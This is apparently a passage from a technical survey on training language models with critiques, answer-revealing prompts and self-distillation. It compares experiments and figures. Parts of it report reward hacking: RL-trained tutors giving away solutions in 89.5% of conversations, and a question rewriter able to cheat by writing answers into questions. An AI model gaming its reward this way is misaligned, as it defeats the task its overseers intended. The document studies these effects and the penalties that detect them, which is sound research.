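A stated answer means something different in SCOP, because the same model acts as critic and Generator. If the model solves the problem inside the critique and copies the result, it has made another attempt, so the fair comparison is with solving the problem again. Trained with SCOP, Qwen2.5-7B corrected about 41% of its wrong answers and kept about 91% of its right ones, apparently on MATH, raising its accuracy from 71.3% to 76.6%. Trained with Bao and colleagues' version of SCoRe, it corrected about 28% and kept about 93%. Over four benchmarks, removing the critique reward lowered SCOP's average from 78.4% to 73.2%. The reward clearly helped, but these figures measure only whether answers were right, not whether the critiques explained errors or solved the problems.

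### Penalties for giving the answer away

Penalties for leakage are more common in work on tutoring, where giving the student the solution defeats the purpose. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, in conversations of up to 16 turns. The tutor's reward is the student's success rate on the problem after the conversation, minus a penalty *λ* (unrelated to RefCritic's *λ*) if a judge model finds that the tutor gave away the solution or was otherwise unhelpful.

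A different model judged leakage in the final test, on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained, *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| *λ* = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| *λ* = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave away solutions. This is consistent with the incentive analysis for a tutor that solves problems well and a student that readily copies. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this behaviour but lowered performance by 5.3 points, so the student evidently didn't need the full solution in most conversations. Larger penalties generally lowered performance more, though not consistently. The tutor with *λ* = 1.25 did better on both measures than the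 one with *λ* = 1.0, so the differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

The drop in student success is also hard to interpret. The student answers the same problem with the tutor's messages still visible, so some of the drop reflects less copying rather than worse teaching. A tutor can also leave the student almost nothing to do without stating the solution. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that weakly penalised tutors sometimes asked questions such as "2+3=?"

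The required penalty depends on how reliably the judge detects leaks. In the strong-critic example, stating the answer raises the chance of success by 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23. If the judge detects 75% of leaks, the expected penalty is 0.75*λ*, so *λ* must be above 0.31 for the hint to be the better choice.

A penalty can also use a model's probabilities instead of a judge's opinion. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions so that other models could solve them more easily. The rewriter earns a reward when the solver is right, so it can cheat by writing the answer into the question. To discourage this, they measure how predictable the right answer is to another model before and after the rewrite, and penalize the rewriter if predictability rises by more than a set factor. For a one-token answer, the increase is the probability after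 the rewrite divided by the probability before, so a rewrite that raises the probability of "75" from 1% to 90% scores 90.

This check needs only one pass through the model and can catch a leak that never states the answer outright. But a good explanation also makes the right answer more predictable, so a strict threshold could penalise useful help. The rewritten questions raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 7.2 points, depending on the model.

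Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, instead changed the test to make revealing the answer less useful. After the tutoring conversation, the student tries a new variant of the problem and sees only its own earlier messages, with each of the tutor's replaced by "(hidden)". A tutor would gain nothing by saying that the coat costs $75 if the student had to price a $200 bicycle after a 10% rise and a 10% cut. The reward also has two pass/fail conditions, that the tutor's statements are correct and that it does not hand over the solution.

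Even with this test, the two conditions mattered. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter tutor, removing them raised the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 31% to 61%. The student's gain hardly changed, closing 25% of the gap to a perfect score with the conditions and 23% without them. The new test made giving away the solution useless but did not penalize it, so training did not discourage it. The conditions also improved the teaching as scored by a separate model, which rated the tutor's replies above a human teacher's in 78% of cases with the conditions and 65% without them. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

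A comparable test for RefCritic would hide the critique after the Generator had revised its solution, then reward the critic if the Generator solved a variant of the problem. That would remove the direct benefit of stating the answer, but the tutoring result suggests that a penalty would still be needed.

Any such penalty depends on what counts as giving the answer away. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues found 93% for the same model. The two groups used different problems, conversation lengths and judges, and the later definition also includes leaving only trivial work to do.

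## Showing the answer to the writer of training data: an experiment that changes only the prompt

A model trained only on its own correct solutions learns nothing from the problems it gets wrong. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *STaR* by showing the model the answers to those problems and asking for reasoning that reaches them. Later methods do something similar, including SCRIT, whose critic sees a reference solution while writing training critiques. But a preprint from July 2026 reports that asking a model to reason towards a known answer can badly damage the training data, even if every solution in it reaches the correct answer.

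### STaR and the case for showing the answer

Zelikman and colleagues worked with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each training problem, GPT-J wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. If the answer was wrong, it tried again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside "grocery cart". Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and removed the hints, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint." They fine-tuned GPT-J on this text and repeated the cycle with the improved model. (The STaR runs in the SCoRe experiments used an adapted version that trained Gemini on its own successful revisions.)

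Showing the answers raised accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, a difference of about eight problems, and the higher figure came after ten more rounds of training. Reasoning written with the answer shown made up about 10% of the final training data for CommonSenseQA and less than 2% for GSM8K, so little can be inferred from these results about training data that consists mostly of such reasoning.

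Zelikman and colleagues also tried to collect more correct solutions without showing the answers, by sampling at a higher temperature. Models trained on these solutions performed worse, because more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. Filtering out such reasoning remained an open problem, especially on questions with few possible answers.

There is a theoretical case for showing the answer. Write *x* for the problem, *y* for the correct answer and *r* for a piece of reasoning. The model writes *r* with probability *p*(*r* | *x*), but the useful training examples are those that lead to *y*. By Bayes' rule, their distribution is

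*p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) / *p*(*y* | *x*).

Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this distribution may be a better source of reasoning. But a model can also sample from it without seeing the answer, if it attempts the problem repeatedly and someone discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer. The remaining attempts follow exactly this distribution. On a hard problem, this may take hundreds of attempts, and showing the model the answer is a substitute that takes less computation.

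It is only a substitute, though, because a model that has *y* in its prompt may write quite different text than it would have written had it succeeded on its own. If the two kinds of text were interchangeable, a student would learn equally well from either.

### The same problems, the same filter and two prompts

In the July 2026 preprint, researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B. The answer-blind prompt contained a mathematics problem and the usual instruction to solve it. The answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and a request for reasoning that reaches it. Qwen3-8B wrote two solutions per problem under each prompt, and the researchers kept the first one whose final answer was correct.

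They then kept only the 935 problems with a correct solution under both prompts, so each problem had one answer-blind and one answer-conditioned solution. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind solutions and another on the answer-conditioned ones, using identical settings. Each training example contained the question and the solution, but no hint. The two students therefore trained on the same questions and final answers, and only the text in between differed.

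Neither student saw an answer during testing. The table gives average percentages over three training runs, and the penalty is the difference in points.

| Test | Student of answer-blind solutions | Student of answer-conditioned solutions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 92.6 | 72.5 | 20.1 |
| Minerva, university-level problems | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
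| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

On MATH-500, the 500-problem test set, the penalty was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in every run. In one pair of runs, the answer-blind student solved 86 problems that the answer-conditioned student missed, while the reverse was true for 8. A difference this large and consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

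Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% before this training, so training on text whose writer had not seen the answer did not improve its score. The experiment mainly measures how much existing ability a model loses by imitating text whose writer had seen the answer.

As a share of the problems the answer-blind student could solve, the penalty grew with difficulty, from 5% on GSM8K to 17% on MATH-500, 21% on Minerva and 38% on AIME. Minerva is hard, but its absolute penalty was smaller than that of MATH-500 because the answer-blind student solved fewer than half of its problems and so had less to lose.

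There was no clear penalty on the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA. The researchers explain this by saying that choosing an option takes little derivation. That fits MMLU better than GPQA, where many of the science questions need several steps. The original model also scored only 54.9% on MMLU and 41.9% on GPQA, which is low for a model that solves 95% of MATH-500. If the test format held back all three versions of the model, it may also have hidden a difference between them.

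Some of the answer-conditioned student's lower score came from responses it didn't finish. These missing answers could exaggerate the loss of reasoning ability, just as unreadable answers inflated the apparent effect of revision in other experiments. But on problems where both students completed a response, the answer-conditioned student still scored 7.3 to 9.5 points lower. Raising the limit on response length to 32,000 tokens did not close the overall gap either.

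### What the prompt asks the model to do with the answer

The answer-conditioned prompt both revealed the answer and asked for reasoning that would reach it. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers kept the answer visible but changed what the prompt asked Qwen3-8B to do with it.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Penalty on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Write the reasoning that reaches the answer | 16.2 |
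| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 4.3 |
| Use the answer only as a final check | 1.3 |
| No instruction to use the answer, which arrives out of band, apart from the request | 0.7 |

This experiment is the closest available test of how asking for a check differs from revealing an answer. Most of the harm came from instructing the model to reason towards the answer, and showing it the answer did little harm by itself. In the coat problem, asking the model why "$75" is right encourages it to start from that figure. If the prompt instead asks it to work out the price and then compare the result with $75, it still has to derive the price.

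The two smallest penalties may be slightly too low. The researchers trained those students with a memory-saving technique, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in one run, about a point above the usual answer-blind result. Even with a point added, both penalties would be far below 16.2.

A more serious limitation of the ablation is that Qwen3-8B had already solved all 935 problems without the answer, so it was able to derive the solution first when told to. A model that is shown the answer because it failed a problem may fail again if it follows that instruction, or return to rationalizing if it doesn't. The ablation therefore shows a good way to avoid damage only on problems for which the model hardly needed the answer.

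Telling a model to hide the answer is also different from telling it to derive the solution. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization* (2026) examined prompts that ask a model to suppress an answer it has seen. The resulting reasoning echoed the answer's wording less, but models trained on it performed worse. Methods such as Critic-CoT and RefCritic run a similar risk, because their prompts tell a critic not to mention what it has been shown. Such a prompt can remove the visible signs of rationalization without making the reasoning more useful for training a student model.

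### Stating the answer first

An answer-conditioned solution to the coat problem might begin, "The answer should be $75. Let me confirm this." The calculation that follows may be correct. But a student that learns to open this way has to guess the answer to a new problem before working it out. If it opens with "The answer should be $80," it may then justify $80.

To measure this habit, the researchers recorded where each solution first stated its final answer. Let *p*ᵢ be that position in solution *i*, *L*ᵢ the length of its reasoning and *N* the number of solutions. The *answer-first rate* is

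AFR = (number of solutions with *p*ᵢ / *L*ᵢ ≤ 0.2) / *N*,

which is the share of solutions that state the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. The rate was 46.8% for the answer-conditioned solutions and about 26% for the answer-blind ones. The typical answer-blind solution first stated the answer 59% of the way through, compared with 30% for the typical answer-conditioned solution.

Even without a hint, a model can reach the answer to an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of its reasoning checking it. If the answer is a small number, it can also appear early by coincidence. These cases may explain why the rate without a hint is as high as 26%. Early answers across many solutions are therefore a sign of rationalization, but a single early answer is only weak evidence of it.

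The researchers next divided the answer-conditioned solutions into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it late or, in a few cases, never stated it in the reasoning. They trained a separate student on each group. Problems with early answers might differ from the others, for example by being easier, so they also trained two students on the answer-blind solutions to the same two groups of problems. These are the results of one set of runs, in percentages:

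| Training data | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned, answer stated early | 64.2 |
| The same solutions without the line that first states the answer | 88.8 |
| Answer-blind solutions to the same 438 problems | 94.0 |
| Answer-conditioned, answer stated late | 86.2 |
| Answer-blind solutions to the same 497 problems | 94.8 |

The two answer-blind students scored almost the same, so the choice of problems cannot explain the gap between the two answer-conditioned students. Subtracting the answer-blind gap from the answer-conditioned one gives

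(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 22.0 − 0.8 = 21.2 points.

Over three sets of runs, this difference averaged 16.9 points. Students trained on solutions with a late answer scored 8.6 points lower than their answer-blind counterparts, and those trained on solutions with an early answer scored 29.8 points lower. The early-answer students also failed to give a readable answer to 15.4% of the test problems, compared with at most 1.6% for students in the other three groups.

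The researchers deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each early solution, then trained a new student on what was left. The deleted text was typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the solution, and deleting it recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points. This is strong evidence that the early statement itself causes much of the loss, although 5.2 points of it remained. It also suggests that Critic-CoT's clean-up, which could leave a stated answer in place, may have been inadequate.

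The students' writing also supports the explanation. When the researchers tested them without a hint, the answer-conditioned student stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the original model. It did so in 74.2% of its wrong solutions but only 44.7% of its right ones, as one would expect from a model that commits to a guess and then justifies it. Harder problems might prompt more guessing anyway, but even on problems that both students solved, the rates were 45.4% for the answer-conditioned student and 35.6% for the answer-blind one.

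That difference depends partly on the definition of "early". The answer-conditioned student wrote longer responses, and the first fifth of a longer response covers more text. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead, the difference on problems of matched difficulty shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The evidence from deleting the answer line doesn't have this weakness, because it measures accuracy.

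Length might also explain why the training solutions differed in value, since the answer-conditioned solutions were shorter than the answer-blind ones for 732 of the 935 problems. To test this, the researchers cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its counterpart and trained another student on the shortened solutions. That student scored 95.0%, almost the same as before. Among the answer-conditioned solutions, the group with early answers was more harmful even though it was longer.

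### Why a correctness filter cannot find the damage

Every solution used to train either student in this experiment had passed a correctness filter, which discards a solution if its final answer differs from the answer key. The two sets of training data were equally correct by that standard, yet the student trained on one set solved 81 fewer of the 500 test problems than the student trained on the other.

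The filter normally works because it is hard to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 450 sound ones and 50 unsound ones pass the filter, so 90% of the solutions that pass are sound.

If the model is given the answer instead of having to find it, it can end every solution correctly, whatever the reasoning, so the final answer is no longer evidence about the reasoning. All 500 sound attempts and all 500 unsound ones pass the filter, and the share of sound solutions stays at 50%.

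Even a filter that checked each step might miss the problem. "The answer should be $75. 80 × 1.25 = 100, and 100 × 0.75 = 75" contains no false statement, and a person might find it a good explanation. But it is weak training data because the answer comes first, which teaches the student to state a conclusion before it has any grounds for one.

Filtering out solutions with wrong final answers can also discard useful data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training a weaker model on model-written reasoning with wrong final answers can improve its performance more than training it on correct solutions written by people. One proposed reason is that model-written text is closer to what the weaker model would write itself. Together with the July 2026 results, this suggests that how a solution develops can affect what a model learns more than whether the final answer is correct.

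Some newer methods therefore look inside the solution. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, describe the most obvious kind of rationalization with the example "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36." Their filter looks for steps that are surprising and that suddenly make the answer almost certain. For each step *t*, it calculates

*R*ₜ = perplexity of step *t* / (uncertainty about the answer after step *t* + 0.01).

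Perplexity is high when a model gives a piece of text a low probability. The uncertainty in the denominator is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 2 and leave an uncertainty of 1, for a ratio of about 2. An unexplained jump to the answer might have a perplexity of 8 and leave an uncertainty of 0.01, for a ratio of 400. HEAL scores each solution by its highest ratio, ignoring the last two steps because a conclusion belongs there, and discards the 20% of solutions with the highest scores.

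A real insight can look much the same, because it may also be unexpected and settle the problem at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that too strict a threshold discards such steps. The filter might also miss a solution that works smoothly towards a known answer.

*Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DASD, a method that intervenes while the model is writing. A copy of the model that can see the reference answer proposes six candidates for the next token. DASD takes the first candidate that the original model, which can't see the reference, gives a probability above 20%. If none qualifies, it takes the first candidate, so that the solution can still include a necessary step the original model would not have found.

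In the DASD study, text written with the reference in view also became less natural for the model on harder problems. Highly surprising segments made up 11.9% of the text on the easiest MATH problems and 30.5% on the hardest. This fits the larger penalties on hard problems in the July 2026 experiment. However, reference-guided text does not harm every model on every task. Ordinary training on it improved Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, although less than DASD did, but lowered accuracy on the MBPP programming problems.

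*RAFT* (2026) combines refined training data with guidance that is conditioned on the answer and applied to text the student model writes itself. Average accuracy on specialised tasks was 23.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of how the answer was used from the effects of the other changes.

### Other models, other writers and code

The July 2026 experiment would matter less if the effect were peculiar to Qwen3-8B. The researchers repeated it with seven other reasoning models, each of which wrote its own training data. They expected the penalty to depend on how much more often a model stated the answer early when it could see it:

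ΔAFR = answer-conditioned AFR − answer-blind AFR.

Anyone can calculate this from a small sample of solutions before training. For four models, the researchers recorded a prediction before evaluating the trained students. The accuracies below are percentages on MATH-500, and the other figures are in percentage points.

| Model | ΔAFR | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty | Predicted |
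|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
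| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | |

Across the eight models, the correlation between ΔAFR and the penalty was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.99). Eight models is a small sample, but the predictions were recorded in advance, which makes the relationship more convincing than a line fitted afterwards would be. The largest prediction error was for Qwen3-1.7B. When the researchers trained that model again on about four times as many problems, the penalty was 24.8 points, very close to the prediction.

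They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students scored below 5% and produced rambling outputs that exceeded the length limit. Its ΔAFR of 45.5 was the highest of all, so the relationship is untested for models with such a strong tendency to state the answer early.

Writing solutions without the answer avoids only one of the ways fine-tuning can do harm. Answer-blind data still lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 12 points, and answer-conditioned data lowered it barely more.

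The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on solutions written by the Nemotron and GLM models. The penalties were 14.8 and 10.2 points, so the penalty does not depend on a model learning from its own solutions. It was less stable when Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B's solutions, at 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs.

The code experiment used a full reference program in place of a final answer. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to MBPP training problems with and without the reference, and the researchers kept 379 pairs in which both programs passed the tests. The student trained on solutions written without the reference passed 68.3% of the problems on MBPP+, a stricter version of the benchmark, compared with 58.8% for the student trained on solutions written with it. On HumanEval+, the figures were 72.8% and 63.6%, but that difference was 1.6 standard errors and might be due to chance.

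Passing a set of tests is harder than matching a number, but requiring it didn't keep copied pieces of the reference program out of the training data. Within the first fifth of the reasoning, 13.0% of the answer-conditioned solutions copied a piece of the program, while 1.3% of the answer-blind ones happened to contain one. Over the full reasoning, the shares were 92.1% and 12.2%.

### Problems the model could not solve alone

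STaR shows the model the answer only for problems it has failed. Its data therefore mixes solutions written without the answer and solutions written with it, and the second group covers problems that would otherwise be missing. The researchers reproduced this arrangement by adding rescued solutions to those Qwen3-8B had written without seeing the answer. The rescued solutions made up 45.8% of the combined data, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.2% to 91.2%.

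If harm rose in proportion to the share of answer-conditioned text, the loss would have been 0.458 × 16.2 = 7.4 points. The new problems may have offset some of the harm. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had more left to learn, rescued solutions made up 27.6% of the data and caused a loss of 1.5 points. The new problems brought no net benefit in either case.

HEAL's results are hard to reconcile with this. Zhang, Yan and their co-authors had Qwen3-32B write solutions to old AIME problems and trained smaller models on them. They gave Qwen3-32B the answer to every problem it solved in fewer than 15 of its first 30 attempts. Solutions written with the answer made up 39% of the data after filtering. Over five tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 58.9% after this training, compared with 51.1% when Qwen3-32B made the same number of attempts without seeing answers.

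Without the filter, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.0% to 42.1%. But the unfiltered version still averaged 54.2% over the five tests, three points more than training on the answer-blind data. Some of that advantage may come from HEAL's staged training, which starts with the answer-blind solutions and adds the answer-conditioned ones later. A staged method without answer-conditioned data averaged 51.7%.

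The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Qwen3-8B already solved 95% of the MATH-500 problems and learned from its own text, so training had little room to improve it and much more room to make it worse. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct started from an average of 40.6% and learned from a stronger teacher. HEAL also gave the answer later in most cases. For 2,544 of its 3,652 answer-conditioned solutions, it kept the beginning of a failed attempt, up to a point where the teacher's uncertainty rose sharply, and revealed the answer only there. Solutions made this way can't open with the answer, and opening with the answer was what harmed Qwen3-8B most.

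Reasoning towards a known answer can also produce sound text. In another 2026 experiment, Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts at each of 50 hard questions, then was given the answers and wrote reasoning to reach them. For more than half of the questions, GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent and found no sign that the writer had seen the answer. This test is more demanding than checking the final answer, but it doesn't establish that a student model would learn well from the text.

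The July 2026 preprint gives strong reason for concern about critique data, but it studied solutions rather than critiques, and only with open models of at most 14 billion parameters. Critiques written with the answer in view may still teach a student model where to look for errors. But a critic without an answer key must also decide whether to object at all, so a habit of starting from a guess could make it reject sound solutions as well as miss errors. The same experiment with critiques would keep the solutions under review fixed, change only the instruction to the critic, and test the trained critics on locating errors.

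## Teachers that see the answer in self-distillation

In the experiments so far, the model that saw the answer also wrote the text that another model learned to imitate. In on-policy self-distillation, the student instead writes a response without seeing the answer, and the teacher, a copy of the same model with the answer in its prompt, scores that response word by word. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own current responses. At first, the teacher's only advantage is usually privileged information, which the student won't have when deployed.

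### How the student learns from its copy

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field up to August 2026, set out the original method, OPSD, by Zhao and colleagues:

1. The student receives only the problem and writes a response of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem and a reference solution. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's response, it reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token.
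3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, using the KL divergence.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the student is working on the coat problem and has written "the cut is also 25%, which is $". It gives "20" a probability of 80% and "25" a probability of 20%. The teacher, which has the solution, gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is

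0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15,

and the update makes "25" more likely, even though the student went on to write "20". A reward for the final answer would tell the student only that the whole response had failed, whereas this method corrects the step that contains the error.

### Checking or revealing, in the teacher's prompt

The student never reads the teacher's prompt, so asking for a check or revealing the answer affects the student only through the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher were an identical copy of the student with the same prompt, it would give the same probabilities, and the student would have nothing to learn at first. A prompt that only asks for checking can therefore teach the student only as much as the request changes the teacher's predictions, which is a strong practical reason to reveal something as well.

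Prompts often mix the two approaches. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the teacher the student's whole attempt, described in the prompt as one that "may be correct or incorrect". This wording is neutral, but the prompt also includes a reference solution and an instruction not to copy or paraphrase it. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), one version of the prompt gives the teacher only the final answer and asks for "a response of your own". Another gives it written feedback on the student's response.

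### Why the student cannot match the teacher

A teacher's probabilities can reveal the reference even if the student never reads it. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that this leak makes the training objective impossible to satisfy.

The coat problem could have two reference solutions, one beginning "Find 25% of $80" and the other "Multiply $80 by 1.25". A teacher given the first predicts "Find" as the first word, and a teacher given the second predicts "Multiply". If each reference appears half the time, the best the student can do is give each word a probability of one half. Its divergence from the teacher is then ln 2, or about 0.69, however long it trains.

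In general, the average loss is

distance from the average teacher + *I*(next token; reference | problem, text so far).

The average teacher is the average of the teacher's predictions over all the references that might accompany the problem. The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reference helps to predict the next token, given the problem and the text so far. It doesn't depend on the student's weights, so training can't reduce it.

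This term does no harm on average, because the pushes towards "Find" and "Multiply" cancel. But each update uses particular references. Yang and colleagues argue that the student first learns what the references have in common, and that pushes specific to each reference then dominate. As these pushes accumulate, the student begins to associate questions with their hidden answers. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bases a remedy on this argument.

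The decomposition is exact, but the account of what happens in training is an interpretation. Pushes that cancel on average might also just make training noisier.

Yang and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell, while references to hidden information kept increasing over 100 steps. In one response, the trained model wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'", although it had none. The student's divergence from the teacher soon stopped falling, whereas it fell steadily with a larger teacher that saw only what the student saw.

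These results show that the student learned something from the teacher's hidden context, but not necessarily the answers. The main experiments used batches of 256 from a set of about 123,000 problems. If the leakage test did the same, 100 steps covered at most 25,600 problems and hardly any would have come up twice, so memorising answers would have helped the student little. A simpler explanation for the example is that a teacher with a reference solution in its prompt assigns high probability to sentences about reference solutions, and the student learned to write them. SCOP's critic may have learned to mention "both solutions" in a similar way.

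The decline also did not erase every gain. In the main comparison, OPSD averaged 52.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% before training and 53.9% for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same problem. But *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and a related method, SDPO, scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. The learning rate may have contributed to the instability in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which followed the original settings and used a rate ten times as high for OPSD and SDPO as for GRPO.

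### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues construct a case in which the teacher always succeeds and the student learns nothing. The task is to write a string of *T* bits that are all the same. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin toss. Two of the 2ᵀ possible strings are correct, so the student's chance of success is 2/2ᵀ, or 1 in 512 for ten bits.

The teacher sees the student's complete string, including the last bit, and recommends that bit at every position. With three bits, it works like this:

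| Student's string | Last bit | Teacher's recommendation at every position |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the teacher wrote its own string by this rule, it would write 1, 1, 1 in the first case and 0, 0, 0 in the second, and it would always be right. But the student has to choose its second bit with only the first bit, a 0, to go on. The last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher recommends 1 half the time and 0 half the time. Averaged over many strings, the teacher's recommendation is to choose 0 and 1 with equal probability, which the student already does.

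A student could solve this task perfectly by repeating its first bit. The teacher's advice never leads the student to this solution, because the teacher coordinates its choices using a bit that the student hasn't yet written. The divergence between teacher and student is entirely mutual information and includes no change that the student can adopt.

The example proves that a teacher can succeed itself without teaching usefully, but not that a teacher with an answer key is useless. The last bit varies from one attempt to the next, but the coat costs $75 every time, and any correct reference favours "25" over "20" in step 2. This shift remains after the averaging. Feng and colleagues prove that the average teacher improves on the student's choice of next token if its shift favours tokens from which the student is more likely to succeed.

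### How much a reference adds

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe if the student could reconstruct it in use, and risky if the student would have to presuppose it. They rank the final answer as the riskiest, followed by a worked solution, a full chain of reasoning, a plan, and a list of criteria for a good answer. They place feedback on errors among the least risky. They describe the ranking as only partially supported.

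In one comparison, accuracy was 5.3 points higher when the teacher saw a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps than when it saw a reference solution. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly at the errors, while the reference solution changed them throughout the response, even where the student was right.

It is less certain that the final answer is the riskiest information to show a teacher, as the ranking suggests. In another comparison, students whose teacher saw only the final answer scored 59.5% on the C-Eval knowledge test, below the 63.0% of students whose teacher saw nothing extra, but the teacher that saw nothing extra was a stronger model. When Kaur and colleagues used self-distillation on reasoning models, showing the teacher the final answer barely changed accuracy, while showing it full solutions lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms.

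Neither kind of comparison shows how much of a gain comes from the reference and how much from self-distillation itself. Zhang, Chow and colleagues separated the two in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (September 2026). For each of 5,319 mathematics problems, they wrote six kinds of reference that all ended in the same correct answer. They also trained students whose teacher had no reference. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's gain after 100 training steps, from a starting accuracy of about 80%.

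| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Ordered key points | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Students gained only about 0.6 points more when their teacher saw the correct answer or the complete reasoning than when it saw no reference, and both differences could be due to chance. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was no longer significant after correction for testing six references. Students improved even when their teacher saw a wrong answer.

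The teacher without a reference still had an advantage because its reasoning mode was on, while the student wrote short responses with reasoning off. Zhang and colleagues tested the students with reasoning on and suggest that training made the model's existing abilities easier to use. In support of this, the gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with reasoning on.

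A reference still mattered in some settings. For SmolLM3-3B, showing the teacher the complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 steps, although all the students later fell below the untrained model. Replacing a polished solution or key points with equally long text about another problem lowered Qwen's score by about two points, in single runs. But the largest difference came when Qwen answered with reasoning off, where students trained without a reference scored 10.8 points higher than those whose teacher saw the complete reasoning. The students trained without a reference also wrote longer responses, and they scored lower than the others when only the first 4,000 or so tokens were graded.

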